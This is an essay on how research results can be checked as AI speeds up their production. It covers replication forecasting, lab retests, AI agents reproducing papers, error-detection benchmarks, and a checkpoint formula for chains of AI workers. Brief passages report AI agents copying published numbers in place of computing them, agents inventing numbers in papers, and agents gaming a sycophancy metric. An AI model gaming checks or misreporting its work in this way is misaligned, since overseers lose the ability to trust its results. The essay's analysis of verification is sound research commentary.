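If people could predict from reading a paper whether its result would replicate, they could check it in hours instead of years. SCORE collected such predictions in two ways. In Replication Markets, participants traded assets whose value depended on whether a claim replicated, so the price served as a prediction. In repliCATS, small groups discussed each claim and estimated how likely it was to replicate, and the organisers combined their estimates.

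*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) compared the forecasts with 37 replications. The markets were right 73% of the time and the discussion groups 68%. Given one claim that replicated and one that didn't, each method had a 76% chance of scoring the replicated claim higher. With only 37 replications, the accuracy figures could be off by about 14 percentage points in either direction. The Center for Open Science reports higher success rates, 78% for the markets and 76% for the groups, using the best-performing measure for each.

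SCORE's three AI systems did worse, failing to distinguish claims that replicated from claims that didn't (Rajtmajer et al., 2026, *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability*).

The Center then ran a three-round public competition. It judged the entries by their Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who knows nothing and always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

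| Round | Claims | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replication rate, top-rated fifth | Replication rate, bottom-rated fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 points above the bottom fifth | – |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 61% | 29% |

The third-round results, which the Center for Open Science published in August 2026, were weaker partly because the models were overconfident. Their training data came from rounds in which slightly more than half of the claims replicated, while the rate in the third round was 46%. The new claims were also few and came from a different project, on health behaviour. After the second round, the Center had written that real use would require models that consistently score below 0.20.

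*How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) takes a purely statistical approach, presenting curves for different fields that predict how likely a significant result is to replicate. Tests against completed replications suggest that such forecasts could be a simple, low-cost alternative to prediction markets. But a forecast can be right on average without helping anyone choose between studies. If 30% of studies replicate, giving every study a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify which ones will replicate.

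For now, forecasts are more useful for deciding what to replicate than for deciding what to believe. Even among the top-rated claims in the third round, 39% failed to replicate. A laboratory that can afford ten replications could use forecasts to concentrate on important claims whose outcome is uncertain. Researchers would still need new replications to train the forecasting models and to check whether they still work. If journals accepted papers based on forecast scores, authors would have a reason to write papers that score well, whether or not the results were true.

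### Experiments that are cheap to repeat

Some experiments are cheap to repeat because a machine can run thousands of them. In drug research, an assay is a standard test of whether a substance has some effect, for example on cells in a small well of a plastic plate. A robot can fill the wells, add a different compound to each and measure the results.

Suppose a laboratory screens 10,000 compounds at $1 each, and 50 of them really work. The assay detects 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The laboratory then retests only the compounds that passed:

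| Stage | Tests | Working compounds that pass | Others that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | 10,000 | 40 | 498 |
| First retest | 538 | 32 | 25 |
| Second retest | 57 | 26 | 1 |

Only 7% of the compounds that pass the screen really work, compared with about 95% of those that also pass two retests. The retests cost $595, a checking ratio of 0.06. They are cheap because the checker doesn't have to repeat the search, as with a Sudoku. However, the laboratory has lost almost half of the compounds that work.

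Retesting removes random errors, but not errors that recur every time the assay is run. If the assay measures light, a compound that glows will pass no matter how often the laboratory repeats the test. The laboratory needs a different kind of assay to catch it.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a case in which a laboratory test could quickly sort good ideas from bad ones. Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford University, was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. He chose two candidates from the literature, and an AI system called Co-Scientist chose three. In assays with live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's three blocked fibrosis and promoted cell regeneration.

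Five drugs are too few to show that the AI system Co-Scientist chooses better than an expert. If two of the five work, there is a 30% chance that both will be among Co-Scientist's three by luck alone. A drug that works on cells in the assay can also still fail in patients, and testing it in patients costs far more than choosing it or testing it on cells.

Google DeepMind and other companies are investing in automated laboratories, where robots carry out experiments with little human help. These laboratories are expensive. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, says in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026) that they are mostly limited to certain chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Robots also can't make cells grow faster. If an experiment depends on eight weeks of tumour growth, robots can run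 more copies at once, but each still takes eight weeks.

### The backlog of untested hypotheses

With AI, hypotheses now take much less work to produce than to test. The microbiologist José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of bacteria spreads resistance to antibiotics. In 2024, before they had published the answer, Penadés described the problem to the AI system Co-Scientist. Within two days it returned five possible explanations, and the one it ranked first matched the team's answer. That suggestion could have saved the team years of pursuing wrong explanations, but it was one of five, and nobody would have known it was correct without the laboratory work.

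*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists for signs of this imbalance. They reported that AI saved them almost seven hours a week on average. 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 44% said that the main bottleneck in their research had moved over the past two years towards later stages such as experiments and data collection.

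These numbers are only suggestive. The researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, so people who use AI often may be overrepresented, as Hall notes. The answers are also the scientists' own impressions, and a backlog can grow for other reasons, such as cuts to a lab's budget.

Checking also uses up part of the time that AI saves. Of the scientists who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of it checking the AI's output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. How scientists check depends on the field. In an interview in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Codreanu explains that a mathematician reviews a proof, while in the physical sciences checking a model's prediction means doing the experiment.

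The survey didn't measure the quality of the waiting hypotheses, although Codreanu suspects that many are worth considering. Their quality affects both the number of discoveries and the cost of checking, because fewer positive results need a second experiment when more of them are right. With 80% power and a 5% false positive rate, 64% of positive results are right if 10% of the hypotheses are true. That share rises to 87% if AI systems propose better hypotheses and 30% are true, and falls to 14% if they produce many weak ones and only 1% are true.

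A laboratory with more ideas than it can test has to choose among them. Codreanu suggests that AI could help by scoring hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and expected value. But these criteria often conflict, since an idea that is easy to test may add little to existing knowledge. About half of the scientists in the survey said AI was already pushing their work towards safer projects, though most also reported broader and more ambitious research agendas.

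## How much can be checked when the research is done on a computer?

Many studies need no laboratory. An economist may download tax records and estimate the effect of a new law, and a machine-learning researcher may train a model in a new way and measure its accuracy. Because the data and code are stored as files, a checker can run the study again without repeating any laboratory work. A rerun shows whether the code produces the published numbers, but not whether those numbers support the conclusion. Checking the conclusion can take as much work as the original study.

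Suppose a team invents a training method, tries it with 50 different settings and reports the best result, 82.8% on a test of 1,000 questions. An older method scores 80% with its standard settings. At $100 per training run, the search costs $5,000. Rerunning the winning setting gives 82.8% again and costs $100, so the checking ratio is 0.02.

The new method may still be no better than the old one. With 1,000 questions, chance makes a score of 80% vary by about 1.3 percentage points. If all 50 versions have a true accuracy of 80% and their scores vary independently, the best will score about 82.8% on average. Testing the winner on fresh questions would expose this kind of luck for very little money. The improvement could also be real but come only from the tuning, in which case the old method would have gained just as much from 50 tries. To test this, the checker has to give the old method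 its own 50 runs for another $5,000, which makes the checking ratio about one.

The evidence needed to check a data analysis may not exist. Suppose unemployment fell in cities that subsidised bus fares. Rerunning the analysis will confirm the fall but won't show whether the subsidy caused it. Perhaps only cities with growing economies could afford the subsidy. To separate the two explanations, the checker needs cities that adopted the subsidy for reasons unrelated to their economies, and there may not be any.

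### Rebuilding results in the social sciences

Even simply rerunning the code used to take a lot of work. *PaperRepro* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) mentions a project that needed 347 researchers to reproduce 110 papers. Some scripts work only in a particular order that nobody wrote down. Others look for data in a folder on the author's computer, or show a graph on the screen without saving it. Zhang and colleagues built an early system that gives this work to AI agents. One agent installs the software and works out the order of the scripts, and another runs and repairs them. Two more compare the results with the paper and write a report.

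Running the authors' code also repeats any mistakes in it. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, therefore had agents rebuild results without the code:

1. A language model extracts a description of the methods from the paper and blanks out the numbers in its tables.
2. An agent receives the description, the blank tables and the original data, and writes new code to fill in the tables.
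3. A program compares every number with the published one.
4. Another agent compares the two sets of code to find the cause of each discrepancy.

The agents never see the paper itself. In early trials that let them see the results, they often copied the numbers.

The test used 48 economics and political science papers that people had already confirmed as fully reproducible. For the three best agents, 85% to 91% of the estimated effects had the same sign as the published ones. The best agent, which ran on GPT-5.4, came within 1.96 standard errors of the published figure more than 80% of the time. This standard is lenient because the standard error allows for variation between samples, and here the data were the same. If the published effect is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.04, anything from about 0.02 to 0.18 counts as a match. The best agent used far more computing than the others, so its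 runs took longer and cost more.

Kohler and colleagues attribute most of the errors to papers that described their methods incompletely, and fewer to the agents. *The Economist*, quoted in Cowen's *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (2026), divides the blame about equally, but adds that the human authors' share grows as the models improve.

A larger test suggests that fuller descriptions might not help much. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) describes an AI system that reanalysed 180 studies and produced a usable effect size for 169. It reached the original conclusion in 80% of cases but came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect in only 24%, and giving it more detail about the methods made no meaningful difference. Human analysts in the SCORE project had similar results, reaching the original conclusion in 74% of cases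 and coming that close to the original effect in 34%. So some of the disagreement probably comes from choices on which competent analysts differ.

*An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) worked on a much larger scale by starting from the original authors' code. Its AI system went through 4,452 sets of data and code from five leading economics journals and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles, or 78%. A flag can mean anything from a misprint in an appendix to a wrong main result, so the 78% is not the share of articles with wrong conclusions.

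The system also ran a robustness check that would be tedious by hand. For 1,908 articles, it tested how the estimates change when the analysis leaves out a single unit, such as one person or one country. In 963 of them, at least one estimate changed by more than 100%. This is not necessarily alarming, because an estimate close to zero can easily double and an article contains many estimates. The papers in Kohler and colleagues' test had an average of 107 estimated effects each. In 496 articles, the system also found a way to run a calculation more than ten times faster without losing accuracy, which speeds up later checks.

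### Reproducing machine-learning papers

Machine-learning papers are harder to reproduce because the checker may have to train a model. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading conference. For each paper, they chose one result, a tolerance and a computing budget in advance. They always picked the cheapest experiment that still supports the paper's main claim. For one paper, the agent has to run its own experiment and reach the claimed accuracy of 79.42% on a set of satellite images.

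| What the authors released | Papers | Success rate of the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data | 33 | 27% |
| Data only | 33 | 15% |

The four agents succeeded in 73 of 400 attempts, or 18%. In an earlier effort, people reproduced 162 of 255 papers, or 64%, without using the authors' code, though those papers were older. Stronger AI models than these four were available in September 2026 and would probably reproduce more.

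The agents rarely ran out of computing time. Failed attempts used an average of 29% of their budget. In 48 attempts, each with a budget of 96 hours on an H100, a chip for training AI models, the agents used 6.2% of the time and reproduced one result. At the $2 per hour that Salunkhe and colleagues assume, that is about $12 per attempt and $570 in total for the one success, not counting the cost of running the agents. The most common mistake, in 63 of the 400 attempts, was to write the whole method without comparing any part with the paper's numbers along the way.

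Checking these attempts took far less work than making them. Another AI model read the logs, traced every reported number to the run that produced it and gave no credit for numbers copied from the paper. The model took minutes per attempt and never repeated the training. Human graders who scored the same attempts mostly agreed with its verdicts (an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). The logs work like a certificate, though a weaker one than a proof, because a complete log can still describe a badly designed experiment.

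When an agent fails to reproduce a paper, either the paper or the agent may be at fault. Suppose 10% of papers are irreproducible, and an agent reproduces 41% of the others. If the agent fails on a paper, the chance that the paper is irreproducible rises from 10% to only 16%. If the agent could reproduce 90% of the reproducible papers, a failure would raise that chance to 53%. Better agents therefore fail less often, and their failures are stronger evidence that a paper is irreproducible.

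### Reading the code without running it

A cheaper check is to look for problems in the code without running it. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ReproRepo*, collected 1,149 machine-learning papers whose users had publicly reported trouble reproducing the results. They hid the reports, gave AI agents the paper and its code, and scored each agent's ten most likely problems against the hidden reports. On papers from the ICLR 2026 conference, the results were:

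| Model | Average cost | Papers with a related problem found | Papers with a reported problem found exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | $0.22 | 82.1% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | $0.29 | 89.0% | 47.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | $1.26 | 89.7% | 59.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $4.07 | 86.5% | 52.0% |

Auditing all 5,355 papers accepted at ICLR 2026 with GPT-5.5 would cost about $6,700. A more expensive model doesn't always check better, since Claude Opus 4.7 cost three times as much per paper and found less. The difference between the last two columns also matters for whoever has to fix the code, because a related problem might be a warning about the right part of the program but the wrong fault, and a person would still have to find the right one.

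The agents seldom raised false alarms about problems that programmers had already fixed. GPT-5.5 did so for only 3.5% of papers, but this figure doesn't measure how many of GPT-5.5's other warnings were false. Every paper in the test also had at least one known problem, so the test didn't measure how often an agent would pass a sound paper.

### The CRED benchmark

Between January and April 2026, the Autonomous Policy Evaluation (APE) project at the University of Zurich used AI to write 1,000 economics papers about the effects of government policies. Its researchers couldn't afford to have experts review them all. If one review takes eight hours at $60 an hour, 1,000 reviews cost $480,000 and take about four work-years. An AI verifier could review the papers instead, but someone would then have to find out how reliable it is.

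*Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) presents a benchmark for this called CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects). It is based on a codebook of the kinds of error that such a paper can contain. The researchers planted errors in the test papers so that they could measure recall, the share of known errors that a verifier detects. Recall can't be calculated for ordinary papers because nobody knows how many errors they contain.

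They give the example of a paper that reports using US Census Bureau data, analysing them with a particular kind of regression and finding an effect of 15 percentage points with a p-value of 0.02. Each of these statements is either true or false, and a reliable verifier should report any error in the data source, the type of regression or the p-value.

In early 2025, the best models found around 30% of the errors. By February 2026 they found five in six, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), a similar benchmark from later in 2025, inserted errors into scientific papers, and the best model identified 39.1% of them.

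The step from 83% to 99% matters more than it may seem. Suppose that 840 of 1,000 papers each contain one serious error, and that the verifier never objects to a sound paper:

| Date | Recall | Flawed papers that pass | Share of passing papers that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 30% | 588 | 79% |
| February 2026 | 83% | about 140 | 47% |
| July 2026 | 99% | about 8 | 5% |

With the February verifier, a paper that passed would have been about as likely to be flawed as sound.

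At the same time, the lowest price at which a verifier could reach 50% recall fell about 90-fold in a year, halving roughly every eight weeks. The price of 20% recall fell more than 400-fold in eight months. These figures are for verifiers that miss at least half of the errors, so they don't give the price of 99% recall. But cheap verifiers can be combined. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that groups consisting mostly of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, gave very good value. If ten verifiers each found 20% of the errors independently, they would find 89% together. They would find fewer if they tended to miss the same errors, and their false alarms would add up.

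### Several errors, confidence and the codebook

The 99% applies to papers with a single error. Recall falls when a paper has several, which is a serious limit because real papers usually do. If a paper had five errors and recall stayed at 99% for each, a verifier would find all of them 95% of the time. If recall fell to 80%, it would find them all only 33% of the time. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott tested only some of the verifiers on papers with two errors, and hadn't yet included all of the newest models. They also measured false alarms with an earlier model, Codex 5.5, so the 99% has no matching false-alarm rate.

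The verifiers' confidence scores are also poorly calibrated. If a verifier were well calibrated, about 1% of the papers it rated sound with 99% confidence would be flawed. Reviewers could then skip the high-confidence papers and check only the doubtful ones. With poor calibration, the flawed share might be 1% or 20%, so reviewers can't use the score to decide which papers are safe to skip.

The benchmark also covers only the kinds of error listed in its codebook, so a verifier could miss every other kind without losing any points. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott don't claim that the list is complete, and they expect to revise it.

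Results from economic theory suggest how much real errors can differ from planted ones. Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026) quotes the economist Alexis Akira Toda, who asked several AI models to check four published theory papers, each with an error that Toda had helped to identify or correct. No model found a true error without substantial human guidance, although ChatGPT Pro sometimes constructed counterexamples and corrected proofs. The sample is small, and the errors were unusually hard to find because, unlike planted errors, they had already got past the journals' referees. Toda concludes that a competent person working with a leading model can do better than current peer review.

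### Errors in AI-written papers

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott applied an AI verifier to the 1,000 APE papers. It found errors in every paper and at least one severe error in 842 of them, according to the article that Cowen quotes. Some of these errors invalidated the paper's main result.

*The Economist* and the verification company Refine did a similar exercise on 100 papers accepted by the five top economics journals in 2026. Several AI models found 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a grave error. The two exercises used different checkers, and a person also reviewed the serious errors in Refine's, which may have removed some false alarms. The gap between 84% and 10% is therefore only a rough guide to how much worse the AI-written papers are. A finding that no paper is free of errors also means little, since even the best journals publish papers with dozens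 of small faults.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University similarly found integrity defects in 114 of 135 papers written by AI agents, and no paper met all the criteria that scientists had set, according to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026). A checker who reads only the manuscript can miss such defects. For example, if an agent invents a number and describes it consistently, only the code and logs can show that no calculation produced it.

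A paper without errors can also be worthless. A verifier can confirm that a tax on umbrellas had no effect on school attendance, but it can't confirm that the result is useful. *The Economist* mentions a comparison of APE papers with published ones, in which the two differed mostly in their ideas and much less in their execution. If so, even a perfect error detector would miss most of what makes the published papers better.

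### Safety research with and without a metric

AI safety research is mostly done on computers, and two studies from August 2026 show how important it is to have a metric. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., 2026) describes AI agents working as safety researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

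*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge research before anyone has done it. The models had to choose the better proposal for safety research in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' verdicts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts.

Even the 60% may be mostly luck. A model that guesses at random has a 4% chance of getting at least that score, which is about 55 of 92 pairs. If ten models guessed at random, the best of them would have about a one in three chance of reaching 60%. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Sarah Wang, 2026) reports a repeat of the test in November, in which two newer models scored close to 50% and one scored below it. Over roughly the same period, error detection in economics papers became nearly perfect.

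The difference fits Wei's "verifier's law". To reduce sycophancy, an agent can change how a model is trained, measure how often the model flatters users, keep the change if the rate falls, and try again. An agent choosing between two proposals has no such measure, because testing the choice would mean carrying out both projects and comparing what they achieve. That might take months, and people would still disagree about which result matters more.

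Expert verdicts can substitute for that test, but they are a much weaker standard. The 77% estimate implies that experts often disagree, and nobody knows whether the proposals they prefer lead to better research. A model that disagrees with them might occasionally be right, but it would be unwise to assume so if the model scores no better than chance, because a laboratory that let it choose projects would in effect be choosing at random.

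But agents can game a metric, as they can any other automatic check. Suppose the test for sycophancy contains questions in which the user states a wrong opinion. A model could learn to disagree whenever a user states an opinion, which would lower its sycophancy score but make it less useful. So checking a safety result includes checking the metric, for example with kinds of questions the agent never saw.

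### Do AI checkers share the producers' blind spots?

Catalini and colleagues have a general theory of why checking becomes the bottleneck. The cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates. The cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience, which don't get cheaper in the same way. The gap between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens. The theory sorts work into four zones:

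| | People can afford to check it | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

The APE papers started out in the runaway risk zone, since AI could write a thousand of them in four months and reviewing them by hand was impractical. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to use such unchecked work anyway, because they get the benefit while others bear much of the risk.

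AI could do the checking, but Catalini warns that AI systems can reinforce each other's errors. They may miss the same errors because they were trained on the same data. Many economists, for example, used a standard regression method for years before others showed that it can give misleading results when places adopt a policy at different times. An AI system trained only on the older papers would probably have used that method in its own research and approved it when checking other papers.

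CRED is evidence against one part of this theory. The cost of checking a paper fell 90-fold in a year for a verifier with moderate recall, so checking costs can fall with the cost of computing, just as production costs do. A codebook helps make this possible, because experts write down once what counts as an error and a machine can then look for it in any number of papers. Human time still limits how fast the codebook grows.

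CRED can't settle the dispute about blind spots, however, because its main test uses planted errors. An AI author makes its own mistakes because it doesn't recognise them, and a similar model may miss them too, but a planted error doesn't depend on what the author overlooked. The people who wrote the codebook could also list only errors they knew about, and a codebook from 2015 might not have included the misleading regression method. A better test would take mistakes that human experts had found in AI-written papers and compare how many the model that wrote the paper detects with how many other companies' models detect.

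The APE papers offer some indirect evidence about how well AI models check each other's work. Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE* describes a process in which Claude writes the papers, eleven models from seven providers help to review them and audit their code, and no model evaluates its own work. A later verifier still found severe errors in 842 of the 1,000 papers. Either the reviewers missed most of these errors or Claude failed to correct them, so using models from several companies wasn't enough. But the later verifier was also an AI, so these weren't errors that all AI systems miss.

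Different verifiers may still tend to miss the same errors, as models from two companies did on Davidson and colleagues' factual questions. To find out which errors they all miss, people can audit a random sample of the papers that pass, as with AI-screened code. Reviewing 300 papers at eight hours each costs $144,000. That is $144 per paper if AI systems write 1,000 papers, but only 14 cents per paper if they write a million, because the sample needn't grow with the number of papers. Human checking then doesn't have to keep pace with AI production, contrary to what Catalini and colleagues fear. However, people have to start a new audit whenever the producer or the verifier changes substantially.

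## How often should a chain of AI workers be checked, and what does it cost?

When each AI worker builds on the last one's result, one early error can spoil everything that follows. If every step has a 1% chance of going wrong, a chain of 100 steps is entirely right only 37% of the time, and a chain of 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. Checking only the finished 1,000-step chain and starting again after each failure would take about 23 million steps on average. Checking after every ten steps and redoing only the failed ten would take the equivalent of about 1,216, even if each check takes as much effort as a step.

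The saving comes from checkpoints and rollback. At a checkpoint, a checker examines the work before anyone builds on it. Rollback means discarding and redoing everything since the last accepted checkpoint. More frequent checkpoints require more checking but reduce the amount of work that has to be redone, so the best interval balances the two.

### The checkpoint law

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derived a formula for the best interval. It uses three quantities:

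- **e**, the step error rate, is the probability that one step gives a wrong result when it starts from a correct state.
- **c**, the check price, is the cost of one check counted in worker steps. If c = 10, a check costs as much as ten steps.
- **k** is the number of steps between checks.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, that the check is always right, and that later steps never undo an earlier error. The last assumption lets the checker judge all k steps from the end result alone.

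The cost follows in four steps:

1. A segment of k steps is right with probability (1 − e)ᵏ.
2. Every attempt costs k + c, whether it passes or not, because the worker finishes all k steps before the check.
3. An event with probability p takes 1/p attempts on average, so an accepted segment costs (k + c)/(1 − e)ᵏ.
4. Dividing by k gives the cost per useful step:

cost per step = ((k + c)/k) × (1 − e)⁻ᵏ

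A cost of 1 would mean no checks and no redone work.

To find the cheapest interval, let b = −ln(1 − e), which is almost the same as e when errors are rare. The logarithm of the cost is then ln(1 + c/k) + bk. Its slope is b − c/(k(k + c)), which is zero when k² + ck = c/b. Solving this quadratic equation gives

k = ½(√(c² + 4c/b) − c)

The best whole number is the one just below or just above this value. When checks take little work and errors are rare, the formula is approximately k = √(c/e).

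At that interval, checks and redone work each add about √(ce) to the cost of a step, so the total overhead is about 2√(ce). Making either the checks four times cheaper or the worker four times more reliable halves the overhead.

### Cheap and expensive checks

With a step error rate of 1%, the law gives these costs per useful step:

| Check price (c) | Best interval (k) | Cost at the best interval | Cost if checking every step | Cost if checking every 100 steps |
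|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 1.065 | 1.11 | 2.73 |
| 1 | 9 or 10 | 1.22 | 2.02 | 2.76 |
| 100 | 62 | 4.87 | 102 | 5.46 |

When a check takes a tenth as much work as a step, checking every 3 steps instead of every 100 cuts the total work by 61%. When a check takes as much work as 100 steps, the best interval saves only 11% compared with checking every 100 steps.

However much work a check takes, the best interval never exceeds 1/b, which is about 100 steps here, because the equation k² + ck = c/b can be rewritten as k = (1/b) × c/(k + c), and the last fraction is always below 1. Beyond that length, segments fail so often that the chain needs more checks in total. Completing 100 useful steps takes an average of 3.3 checks with a check every 50 steps, 2.7 with one every 100, and 3.7 with one every 200. Waiting longer than 100 steps therefore increases both the work and the number of checks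 needed.

Unreliable workers need frequent checks, even when a check takes far more work than a step. If half of all steps go wrong and a check takes as much work as ten steps, checking every step is still best. Each useful step then takes 22 steps' worth of work, because each attempt takes 11 and half of the attempts fail. Checking every second step raises this to 24, and checking every third step raises it to about 35.

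Workers' reliability matters more when checks are expensive. With cheap checks, halving the error rate reduces the overhead by about 30%. With very expensive checks, checking accounts for nearly all of the cost, and halving the error rate roughly halves the total. For example, the cancer biology project spent about $30,500 per completed experiment. If each check costs that much, and an AI step costs $1 and goes wrong 1% of the time, the best interval between checks is about 99 steps and each useful step costs about $836. At an error rate of 0.5%, each useful step costs about $418.

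### The older rule for computers

Checkpoints come from computing, where a long program saves its state from time to time so that a crash doesn't force it to start again. In *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974), Young showed that the best time between saves is roughly √(2 × time to save × average time between failures). For an IBM computer that failed about every 15 hours and took 15 seconds to save, the best interval was 21 minutes.

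*A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (Daly, 2006) refined the rule for cases where saving takes a long time compared with the time between failures. If saving takes at least twice the average time between failures, Daly's formula sets the interval equal to that average, which corresponds to the limit of 1/b in the checkpoint law.

Young's rule has a factor of 2 under the square root that Zhao and colleagues' approximation, √(c/e), does not. Young assumed that people notice a crash immediately, so a crash destroys half an interval's work on average. An AI worker that makes a mistake usually carries on to the end of the segment, so the whole segment is lost. With e = 0.01 and c = 1, Young's rule would give 14 steps instead of 10.

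Computers can also make silent errors, for example when a cosmic ray changes a stored value. In *Assessing the Impact of Partial Verifications Against Silent Data Corruptions*, Cavelan, Raina and colleagues (2017) give the best interval for these errors as √(average time between errors × (time to save + time to verify)), without the factor of 2. Saving an AI worker's text or program takes almost no time, so the sum in the formula is roughly the time to verify.

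The checking interval only needs to be roughly right. Checking every 14 steps instead of every 10 raises the cost per useful step only from 1.22 to 1.23. Even a poor estimate of the error rate has a limited effect on cost. If a team assumes an error rate of 1% when it is really 4%, and so checks every 10 steps instead of every 4 or 5, the cost per useful step is 1.65 instead of 1.47.

### When a longer segment costs more to check

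The law assumes that each check takes the same amount of work, however many steps it covers. Running a program's full set of tests nearly fits this assumption, because the tests take about as long after ten changes as after one. Repeating an experiment also takes the same work whether the claim came from two steps of reasoning or twenty. But a reviewer who has to read every change does ten times as much work on ten changes as on one.

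If a check costs v for each step it covers, the best interval is one step. The cost per useful step is (1 + v)/(1 − e)ᵏ, which grows with k because waiting lets workers build on errors for longer without reducing the amount of reading. With v = 1 and e = 0.01, checking every step costs 2.02 per useful step, and checking every 100 steps costs 5.46.

The cost of many checks has a fixed part and a part proportional to the amount of work checked. In an earlier example, a human review cost $11 and the AI-written change cost $1. Perhaps $10 of the review went to getting to know the project and $1 to reading the change. Zhao and colleagues show that the original formula still gives the best interval if c is the fixed part divided by one plus the proportional part, here 10/(1 + 1) = 5. With an error rate of 1%, the reviewer should look at about 20 changes at a time. This costs $3.06 per useful change,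 compared with $12.12 for reviewing each one separately.

### What gets past an imperfect checker?

Real checkers make mistakes. Let A be the false acceptance rate among wrong results and R the false rejection rate among right ones. If the worker retries each step until the checker accepts it, the share of accepted steps that are wrong is

q = eA / (eA + (1 − e)(1 − R))

The numerator is the probability that an attempt is wrong and passes. The denominator is the probability that an attempt passes, whether right or wrong, so its reciprocal is the average number of attempts until one passes. A chain of n steps contains at least one undetected error with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

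Zhao and colleagues give an example in which 5% of steps go wrong, the checker accepts 1% of wrong results and rejects 5% of right ones, and a check costs a fifth as much as a step. About one accepted step in 1,800 is wrong, so a chain of 1,020 steps has a 43% chance of containing an error. If every step must pass two independent checks, the chances of accepting a wrong result and of accepting a right one are both squared, to 0.01% and about 90%. The chance of an error in the chain then falls to 0.6%, while the cost per accepted step rises from 1.33 to 1.63 times the cost of producing a step once.

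Combining this cheap check with a perfect but more expensive one works even better. Suppose the perfect check costs two steps:

| Method | Cost per useful step | Chance of an error in 1,020 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One cheap check on every step | 1.33 | 43% |
| Two cheap checks on every step | 1.63 | 0.6% |
| Perfect check every 5 steps | 1.81 | 0 |
| One cheap check on every step, perfect check every 51 steps | 1.41 | 0 |

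The cheap check removes most errors early, so the perfect check rarely sends work back and can cover a much longer segment. Cavelan and colleagues found a similar benefit for supercomputers. One detector in their paper catches only about half of silent errors but takes almost no time to run, so a computer can use it between full checks.

Repeating a cheap check doesn't help with errors that the checker misses every time, just as repeating a light-based drug assay never exposes a compound whose own glow causes a false result. When Zhao and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as a checker, it accepted natural errors at a different rate from errors they had planted. This is another reason for caution about benchmarks with planted errors, such as CRED.

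### A test with GPT-6 Astra

Zhao and colleagues tested the checkpoint law on chains of 16 arithmetic steps. In each step, GPT-6 Astra multiplied a number by a constant, added a second constant and kept the last 16 digits. The model got 4.9% of steps wrong on a separate set of chains. From this, they predicted that it would complete 44.8% of new chains correctly without any checks, and it completed 51 out of 100 correctly.

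They then checked the work at different intervals, with the check price set at 1, 4 or 16 steps. The predicted best intervals, among those tested, were 4, 8 and 16 steps, and the measured ones were the same. The model also needed about as many retries as predicted:

| Steps between checks | Predicted attempts per segment | Measured attempts per segment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.051 | 1.049 |
| 4 | 1.222 | 1.208 |
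| 16 | 2.230 | 2.083 |

In a final test, the researchers used a rule fixed in advance to choose between several methods, including no checks, repeated sampling, checking every step and rollback. The aim was to fail on at most 10% of chains with as little work as possible. When a check took as much work as 0.874 steps, the rule led them to rollback with a check every four steps. This method failed on 1 of 100 new chains and took the equivalent of 25.2 steps per chain, exactly as predicted. It also took the least work of the methods that met the target.

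But ordinary code checked the segments. Because the constants were known, the code could combine several steps into one multiplication and one addition and compare the answers. The same code could do the whole task for almost nothing, so nobody would need an AI model for it. The test confirms that the law predicts the cost of retries for a real model, but it doesn't show that a similarly reliable check exists for work people would want to delegate.

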